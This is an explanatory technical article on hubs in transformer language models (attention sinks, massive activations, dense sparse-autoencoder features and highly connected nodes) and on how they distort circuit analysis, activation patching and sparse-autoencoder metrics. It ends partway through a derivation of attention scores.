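# Highly connected components in transformers and their effect on circuit analysis

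## Background: circuits and four ways a component can be highly connected

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, revises those lists layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside such a network produce which outputs. One of its main methods, circuit analysis, explains a behaviour in terms of a small set of the network's parts and the connections among them.

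Some parts of a transformer, called hubs, fit that picture badly because they interact with far more of the network than a typical component does. For example, the first token of a text often receives a large share of the attention in most of the network, whatever that token is. A few activations can also grow to thousands of times the typical size. Hubs may only clutter a circuit diagram, or they may make it wrong, depending on how the analyst measures connections and what the method assumes.

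### Inside a transformer

At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector that a lookup table holds for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it through one linear map and write to it through another, and whatever a layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it. Because reading and writing are both linear, an analyst can multiply the write matrix of an early layer by the read matrix of a later one. The product, a set of virtual weights, gives the strength of the direct connection between the two layers, however many layers lie in between. Linearity also means that no coordinate of the stream is special in principle,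 because rotating every matrix that touches the stream would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Several kinds of hub nevertheless sit in fixed coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside, on the ground that neighbouring weights can absorb it up to a variable scaling factor. With hubs, that factor matters a good deal. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation: each block (an attention layer or an MLP layer) works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to the original. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for block $i$ as

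$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $H_i$ holds one row $h$ per token, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the row's length. A learned scale for each coordinate usually follows, but the next weight matrix can absorb it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the formula as a cheaper form of the older layer normalisation, which also subtracts the vector's mean. They hypothesised that models could do without the subtraction, and running time fell by 7% to 64% across the models they tried.

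Because RMSNorm divides by $\lVert h\rVert$, each output coordinate depends on all the input coordinates. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each of size 0.2, has length 12.8, so RMSNorm multiplies everything by 5 and each coordinate comes out at 1. If one coordinate is changed to 2,600, the length rises to about 2,600 and the multiplier drops to roughly 0.025. The other 4,095 coordinates then come out at 0.005, so the next block receives almost nothing from them.

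Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors at every position from the normalised stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs only over the current and earlier positions. This is the softmax function. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, passes the total through an output matrix and writes the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and additively. Each splits into a part that settles where to attend (the QK circuit, from queries and keys) and a part that settles what to carry across (the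 OV circuit, from values and outputs). The weights are always positive and always sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere.

MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. In the Llama family and many models built like it, the layer computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

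where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The entries of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons, typically three or four times as many as the stream has coordinates. Because the formula multiplies two readings of the same input, an output can grow with the square of that input, and this is where massive activations begin.

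### Circuits and the tools for finding them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the analyst, produces a given behaviour. The components may be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or smaller units that the analyst extracts first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for extracting units: heads and layers do many unrelated jobs, and a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than neurons.

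The basic test of a component is activation patching. An analyst runs the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies one component's activation from the run on the Eiffel Tower into the run on the Colosseum, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. A cruder variant, ablation, overwrites the activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Patching takes a fresh run of the model for every component, which gets expensive when there are thousands of them. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation in the run under study, $a'$ its value in the other run and $m$ the measured output, the estimated effect of the patch is

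$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate is a linear approximation around $a$, so it can be inaccurate if the output is nonlinear.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies the smaller units. It is a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active directions in a large learned dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as

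$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $\sigma$ a function that leaves most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, with its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the hope is that each corresponds to something a person can recognise. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while holding down the number of active features, either with a penalty or with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, used four times as many features as the stream has coordinates and let 64 of them be active at once. They scored the fit by the fraction of variance unexplained,

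$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation, and found that massive activations distort both this score and rankings of features by importance. A companion quantity is the PC1 share. The first principal component is the single direction along which activations vary most, and the PC1 share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along it.

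A transcoder has nearly the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and approximates the layer's output. Its features can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features only describe an activation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, whose features each take their input from the stream at a single layer but help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with this transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts.

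They built attribution graphs from transcoder features. The nodes are the features active on one prompt, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the sum over all linear paths from the direction $s$ writes to the direction $t$ reads. To keep those paths linear, the method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edge weights. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads attended where they did.

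### Three assumptions that hubs might break

Circuit analysis assumes that a small subset of components suffices for a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found some support for this when they pruned their graphs, typically removing nine nodes in ten and losing about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hubs complicate such pruning, because a component that every behaviour needs would belong to every circuit and explain nothing about any one of them. In an extreme example from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of LLaMA2-7B's millions of activations to zero, and its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts) rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they set the same activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47. Patching between two prompts that share a first token also shows no effect for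 anything stored at that token, because later tokens can't influence it and its activations are identical in both runs. The measured importance of the same few activations therefore depends on what the analyst replaces them with.

Circuit analysis also assumes that each component directly affects few others, since the diagram would otherwise be unreadable. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this, because every layer can read everything in the residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, it is plausible because the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions while a head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads can easily write to places where they do not interfere with each other. But there is evidence against the assumption even without considering hubs. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges,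 or at least dozens of edges per node. Outside language, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes the graph of a biology transformer as "dense rather than sparse". However, that graph comes from ablations, which register effects that arrive through intermediate features as well as direct ones, so it cannot show how many direct connections a feature has.

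The remaining assumption is that an intervention is small enough for a linear estimate to hold. Attribution patching explicitly relies on this. Moving a coordinate from 2,600 to zero is a large step, and through RMSNorm it rescales every other coordinate at that token. Softmax is nearly flat once one token holds almost all the attention, so a gradient taken there can miss a large effect. Attribution graphs make their edges exactly linear by freezing the model's nonlinear parts, but those parts change when the analyst perturbs the real model. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is good near the prompt it was built on and worse further away. Their perturbation tests agreed qualitatively with the graphs in most cases, with some deviations.

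A hub can violate one of these assumptions without violating the others. For example, a huge value that is the same on both prompts affects many components, which conflicts with the assumption that components have few connections. But it adds nothing to the difference $a'-a$, so it need not make a linear estimate inaccurate.

### Four senses of "highly connected"

An attention sink is a token that is highly connected because many heads give it a large share of their attention, whatever its meaning. It is often the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that above the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads throughout the model attend heavily to the first token. When they let Llama-2-13B keep only a sliding window of 1,024 recent tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside 1,020 recent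 ones brought it down to 5.40. To test whether the content of those four tokens mattered, they replaced them with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, so the improvement came almost entirely from the tokens' position. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, cite a measurement in which the first token was the most attended in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

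The second sense is magnitude in the residual stream. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured a largest value of 2,622 against a median of 0.2. The extreme values were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A short text had at most four of them among about 40,000 values. Newer models can have much larger ones. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values above 65,536 in Gemma 3, which overflow the 16-bit format that many people use to run such models.

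Magnitude has a second form, the constant offset, that is easy to confuse with a massive activation. In a constant offset, some coordinates have a large value that is nearly the same at every token, whereas a massive activation appears at only a few tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found something close to a constant offset in the final layer of the language model XLNet, where one coordinate averages 180 and the others average about −0.08. The match is inexact because coordinates like this one also varied unusually widely from token to token.

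A feature can also be highly connected in the sense that it is active on many tokens. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on nearly all tokens. Sun and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and many dense features in the model Gemma 2 2B have recognisable functions. Feature 15287 at layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens and affects how likely the model is to produce tokens that begin with R. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 start with that letter. Other dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

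Finally, a component can have unusually many strong connections in a graph. The clearest count comes from Geneformer, a transformer that takes in the gene activity of single cells rather than text. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) set each of 4,065 features at layer 5 to zero in turn and counted the features at three later layers that shifted consistently by more than half a standard deviation. The median feature had 284 such connections and the most connected had 2,138; 72 features, or 1.8%, had more than 1,000. The test used only 20 cells per feature and counted effects by any route, so a count of virtual weights in a language model could be quite different.

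These properties often occur together. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the tokens with massive activations are also attention sinks. But they can occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation in the models they trained, and the attention sinks remained. The two can also appear at different layers. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that magnitude jumps two layers before attention does in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token of LLaMA3-8B has a far longer residual vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. Many heads attend to this token, but it adds very little to their output. Features that fire often can also have little influence.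 Some of the dense features in Gemma 2 2B lie along directions with little direct effect on the next token, and removing certain of these barely changed how spread out the model's predictions were.

### Early history

The study of hubs began with models of the BERT family, which read a whole text at once, fill in blanks, and normalise the stream itself after each addition. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) zeroed 48 normalisation weights belonging to two "outlier dimensions" of RoBERTa, and its prediction loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing 48 random weights left the loss at 2.00. In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates often dominate standard measures of similarity between token vectors without dominating the model's behaviour. The two findings are compatible because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension in every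 layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel tested one late layer at a time. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, then linked magnitude to attention. When they removed BERT's outliers, the vertical stripes in its attention maps, where many positions attend to one special token, disappeared. Engineers ran into outliers when they tried to store large models in 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted about 150,000 outliers per sequence in models of 6.7 billion parameters, all in six coordinates. Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023 while trying to run models on endless streams of text, and Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in 2024. Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked whether massive activations were the same as the outliers of Dettmers and colleagues,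 which are large at a sizeable share of tokens. They found 10 such outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried a massive activation.

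## Measuring hubs before starting an analysis

With a few forward passes over ordinary text, an analyst can find a model's attention sinks and massive activations and compute its PC1 share before patching anything or training a sparse autoencoder. Counting how often features fire, or how many strong connections they have, requires trained features. Attention received shows where softmax may be saturated, which could make attribution patching miss an effect. Activation magnitude shows the tokens where an intervention would also rescale every other coordinate through RMSNorm. The PC1 share shows how far to trust a sparse autoencoder's fit score and its ranking of features.

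### Attention received by each token

The usual measure comes from Gu and colleagues. For each head, they average the attention that token $j$ receives from every position that can see it:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} A_{ij}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. A head has a sink at token $j$ if $\alpha_j$ exceeds a cut-off $\varepsilon$, and the model's score is the share of all its heads that have one. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first token was a sink in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Gu and colleagues admit that there is no principled way to choose the cut-off. They settled on 0.3 because it is strict but less sensitive to text length than higher values, and they recommend fixing the length, for example at 64 tokens.

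Sink scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable, because evenly spread attention gives each token a smaller share in a longer text. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, give a formula for this even share. They average only over positions from 16 onwards (counting from zero), which excludes the early positions, where the first token gets a large share simply because there are few tokens to attend to. By this formula, the first token's even share is 2.8% in a text of 64 tokens, so a cut-off of 0.3 is about 11 times the even share. In a text of 256 tokens, the even share is 1.1%, and the same cut-off is about 26 times the even share.

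Yang and Song also use the measure to find the layer where a sink forms, which they define as the first layer in which at least half the heads pass the cut-off. To see how much this layer depends on their choices, they tried 24 combinations of cut-off, required share of heads and starting position. The median formation layer was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Qwen3-8B in all 24. But it ranged from 5 to 8 for GLM-4-32B and from 6 to 11 for GLM-Z1-32B, so a single quoted layer means little for a model like GLM-Z1.

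$\alpha_j$ is also worth computing for every token, not just the first. In an experiment in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), replacing one token with an end-of-sequence marker moved the strongest sink to the marker in 88% to 95% of evaluations with standard attention. Averages for tokens near the end of a text are noisy because few later positions can attend to them, so the experiment excluded any token with fewer than $T/8$ positions after it.

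The text should be ordinary. When Gu and colleagues fed models a single repeated token, the sink score fell to zero in Mistral-7B and both LLaMA models. The sink mechanism was still there, but every copy of the token had the same massive activations, so attention spread across the copies. Random tokens are much less of a problem, and LLaMA3-8B still scored 91% on them.

### The largest coordinate against the median

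Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed the standard test for a massive activation. A coordinate $x_i$ of a token's residual vector counts if

$$|x_i| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |x_i| > 1000 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |x_j|$$

The measurement should use a layer's output vector, taken after the attention and MLP results are added to the residual stream and before the next normalisation. A small sample of text is enough, since *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that the pattern varies little between inputs. The choice of first token also makes little difference, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produces a massive activation when placed first.

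The test has to cover every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so checking only layer 1 would miss them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 recent models on the same 5,000 texts and found that they don't all peak at the same layer. Magnitudes jump early and then plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but build up gradually in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. Looking for a jump would also fail on Gemma 7B. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), its first token has a large norm from the start, and the gap between that norm and the others opens because the other tokens' norms shrink.

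Of the 24 models, 20 passed the test. Among the four that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a peak of 7,968, about 570 times the median of 13.9 at that token. The other three, all Qwen3.5 models, had peaks between 122 and 956, less than 300 times the median. It is better to report the peak and the median than only pass or fail, because a value of 7,968 can distort far more than one of 122. The ratio also has to be computed at every token, because the token with the largest value may not have the largest ratio. Chen and colleagues count Gemma-2-2B as a pass, yet its listed peak of 2,992 is only 59 times the median at the same token, so presumably another token met the criterion.

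Measuring activation magnitude can't replace measuring attention, even in models that have both kinds of hub. Yang and Song ran 50 prompts through Qwen3-8B and found that the attention sink formed at layer 3 in 10 of them and at layer 7 in the other 40. But the ratio of largest to median activation first passed 10,000 at layer 6 in all 50. Every threshold they tried between 2,000 and 20,000 gave the same layer. Lower thresholds gave earlier layers because moderate outliers already exceeded them.

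### The PC1 share, with a small example

To compute the PC1 share, subtract the average activation $\bar{x}$ from every vector, form the covariance matrix and compare its largest eigenvalue with the sum of all of them:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\bar{x})(x-\bar{x})^\top\big], \qquad w_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Subtracting the average removes most of any constant offset, so a model can have a large offset and a low PC1 share. A separate ratio, $\gamma$, therefore measures the offset.

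In this example, a text has five tokens, each with an activation of two coordinates. The first token has a massive activation, $(100,0)$. The other four have ordinary activations of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$.

- Without the first token, the average is zero and each coordinate has a variance of 0.5. The PC1 share is 50%, the lowest possible value with two coordinates.
- With the first token, the average moves to $(20,0)$. The squared deviations in the first coordinate are 6,400, 361, 441, 400 and 400, which gives a variance of 1,600.4. The variance in the second coordinate is 0.4. The PC1 share is $1600.4/1600.8$, or 99.98%.

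The four ordinary tokens are identical in both cases. If a second token with the value $(100,0)$ appears later in the text, dropping the first position leaves the five vectors above, and the share is still 99.98%.

More generally, if a fraction $p$ of tokens lies at a distance $M$ from the average of the rest, those tokens add $p(1-p)M^2$ to the variance. In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 100^2 = 1600$. For a value of 2,600 at one token in 128, roughly the situation in LLaMA2-7B, the added variance is about 52,000. If the 4,096 coordinates of ordinary tokens each have a standard deviation of about 0.2, they contribute about 164 in total, so the PC1 share would be 99.7%.

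The formula also explains why the share is smaller for longer texts, where the first token is a smaller fraction of the data. For layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049.

In their main experiments, which used short passages from Wikipedia, the share at the middle layer was 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.96 in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, 0.93 in Pythia-160M, 0.78 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B. In every model with a share of 0.93 or above, the features ranked most important recurred less reliably between training runs than features in general.

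These figures apply only to the middle layer. In Pythia-160M, the share is 5% for the embeddings, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. The final normalisation reduces it to 6%. In copies of the model with random weights, the share stays near 4% or 5% throughout, so training produces the dominant direction. The relevant measurement is at the layer where the sparse autoencoder will go.

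### Dropping the first position

If massive activations occurred only at the first token, an analyst could avoid them by discarding that token. The makers of several public collections of sparse autoencoders, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, do something similar by leaving out start, end and padding tokens. Delisle and Tan tested the idea by recomputing the PC1 share on the remaining tokens. The table gives their results for texts of up to 128 tokens. BOS is the beginning-of-sequence token, which many tokenizers add in front of a text.

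| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

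Dropping the first position works for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token, where the share falls from 97% to 3%. It barely changes the share for Qwen-2.5-7B or the Pythia models, whose massive activations must also occur at later positions. The Llama result depends on the tokenizer adding the BOS token. Without it, the share is 91% even after dropping the first position. This fits what Sun, Chen and colleagues saw in LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop or line break also carried massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* points out that their study left out the BOS token by default, although most models expect one. The measurement should use the same tokenization as the later analysis.

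In the Gemma rows, dropping the first position left the share unchanged at 70.79% for texts of up to 512 tokens. Most likely the first position held padding and the BOS token came later, so the exclusion didn't remove it. Removing special tokens by name brought the share down to 12%.

Filtering tokens by the length of their residual vectors finds the ones responsible more reliably than skipping the first token, because it doesn't assume where they are. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed every activation longer than five times the median. This took out 0.8% of the tokens at layer 7, and the PC1 share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result depends on the cut-off, though. At layer 30, cut-offs of five and ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cut-off of twenty times removed no tokens. The model still uses the tokens this filter finds, so it doesn't follow that a sparse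 autoencoder should train without them.

### Models that need a different measure

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models break the assumption that a head's attention to the tokens sums to one. Each head has a learned sink logit $b$, an extra term in the softmax that belongs to no token and carries no value vector. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes the attention weights as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

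The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, and the missing share, $1-\sum_j A_{ij}$, is attention that the head places on nothing. Suppose a head puts 60% there, 20% on the first token and 20% on all the rest. The first token's weight of 0.2 fails the cut-off of 0.3, but it becomes 0.5 and passes if the analyst first rescales the weights on real tokens to sum to one. Neither number describes the head well, so it is better to report the missing share and the first token's unscaled weight separately.

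A learned sink and a first-token sink can both be large in the same model. In an experiment in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss absorbed most of the sink-like attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. That model also still has massive activations; Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 against a median of 5.9.

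The layers of gpt-oss alternate between full attention and a sliding window of recent tokens. Once the first token has left the window, it receives zero attention in the sliding-window layers by construction. A plot by layer then shows the sink vanishing and returning, even if nothing about the first token has changed. Yang and Song therefore measure sinks in gpt-oss only at full-attention layers. Similarly, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) counts only the softmax layers in models that mix softmax attention with other kinds of layer.

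For Qwen3.6-27B, that restriction isn't enough. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and even among those, sinks don't form at one particular layer and then stay. Yang and Song ran 50 prompts of 256 tokens. At layer 15, 11 prompts had a sink by their criterion, and at layer 19, the next full-attention layer, none did. The count was 11 again at layer 47 and zero again at layer 51. Of the 27 prompts that had a sink at any layer, only 5 still had it at the next full-attention layer after it first appeared.

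The layer where a sink first appeared also depended on the settings. With 64 tokens, 45 of the 50 prompts had a sink in at least one layer, usually first at layer 15. With 256 tokens, first appearances were spread over layers 15, 47, 55 and 59, and they came later still when the average covered only positions from 64 onwards. The rise and fall persisted under all these settings. For a model like this, an analyst should record the share of heads with a sink at every full-attention layer and check the layers that a circuit passes through.

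## Tracing how massive activations form and attract attention

Once analysts know which tokens and layers have massive activations, they can use the model's weights to find where those values come from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this for Llama and Qwen models. In their account, one or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream, where they persist through the middle of the network until a few late blocks cancel them. While the values persist, normalisation turns every affected token into nearly the same vector, which attention heads can easily single out.

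### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and MLP blocks in one sequence, so block 4 is the MLP of layer 2. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes the massive activations and block 62 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 (the MLP of layer 7) writes them, and blocks 70 and 72 (the MLPs of layers 35 and 36) cancel them. Yang and Song place the jump in Qwen3 8B at layer 6, probably because they count layers from zero. The blocks that write massive activations are MLPs, but attention blocks can cancel them. In Qwen3 14B, the cancelling block is block 79, an attention block.

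The plateau occurs because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block cancels it. Blocks in the middle of the network typically add values to the affected coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, a head in layer 20 that reads such a coordinate is therefore reading the output of one MLP in layer 2 almost directly. In a circuit diagram, that MLP would have a strong edge to nearly every later layer.

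### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

Let $h$ be the normalised input to an MLP layer. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects neuron $i$ to output coordinate $k$. If the gate readings $g_i \cdot h$ are large and positive, SiLU drops out of the formula and output coordinate $k$ becomes

$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

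A number equals its own transpose, so $h^\top U_k h = h^\top U_k^\top h$, and we can replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_m$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, which gives

$$F(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k h = \sum_m \lambda_m (s_m \cdot h)^2$$

In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one eigenvalue, $\lambda_\star$, is far larger than the rest for the coordinates that carry massive activations. Other coordinates have no such outlier. Only the term with $\lambda_\star$ then matters. RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $s_\star \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the eigenvector. Therefore

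$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The paper prints the last line as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. This appears to be a slip, because the line above it still has the square.)

The factor $d$ makes the output so large. With $d = 4096$, an input that points in a random direction has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of $1/4096$, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. An input that points exactly along $s_\star$ produces $4096\,\lambda_\star$. An output of 2,600 therefore requires a $\lambda_\star$ of only about 0.63 with perfect alignment, or about 2.5 with $\cos\theta = 0.5$. The same weights can barely change most tokens while giving one token a very large value.

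This outlier arises because $W_{\text{down}}$ has an unusually large entry for certain neurons whose gate and up rows are almost parallel. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the neuron computes $c\,(g_i \cdot h)^2$, which responds to only one direction. The matrices $U_k$ with unusually large entries appear only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, they belong to coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, which also carry the massive activations.

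The affected coordinates also share nearly the same $s_\star$, so they rise together in fixed proportions that depend on the ratios of their eigenvalues. Since $\cos^2\theta$ is never negative, the massive activation has the same sign as $\lambda_\star$. An MLP that cancels the activation by the same mechanism needs an eigenvalue of the opposite sign.

### Why the first token triggers it

The amplifier runs at every position, so something else has to turn the first token towards $s_\star$. Because the first token can attend only to itself, its attention weight is 1 in every head, and the attention layer reduces to a fixed linear map, the sum over heads of the product of the value and output matrices. This map is the same for every prompt, so training can shape it to push whatever token comes first towards $s_\star$. For later tokens, attention mixes in other tokens' values.

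This is why almost any token gets a massive activation when placed first. The few exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings have barely moved from their initial values.

Full stops and line breaks produce activations in the same direction through a different mechanism. Their embeddings nearly align with the learned scales of RMSNorm, so they are unusually long after normalisation. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens then attend to the token itself, whatever came before it. This effectively makes it like a first token, so the same linear map applies to it.

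This also explains why every copy has the same massive activation when a text consists of one repeated token. The value vectors are identical, so their average equals any one of them, and every copy receives the same attention output as the first.

### How normalisation makes the token easy to find

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, and one of them is raised to 1,000. The vector's length increases from 64 to $\sqrt{1000^2 + 4095} \approx 1002$. RMSNorm then reduces the large coordinate to 63.9 and the others to 0.064.

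After normalization, the large coordinate can't exceed 64, the square root of the number of coordinates. Raising its input from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the output only from 63.9 to 64.0. Once a massive activation dominates the vector, further growth makes little difference to the next block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34%.

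Normalisation also removes most of the differences between affected tokens. If two tokens both have a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and unrelated values of $+1$ or $-1$ elsewhere, their cosine similarity is 0.996, whereas it would be about zero without the large coordinate. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens that carry massive activations differ before block 4 and have similarities close to 1 after it.

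The key vector of such a token is then almost fixed. A head computes keys by multiplying the normalised vector by $W_K$. If only coordinate $c$ is large, the key is about 64 times the weights that read coordinate $c$, which we can call $w_c$. Ignoring the rotation that many models use to encode position, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{64\,(q_i \cdot w_c)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

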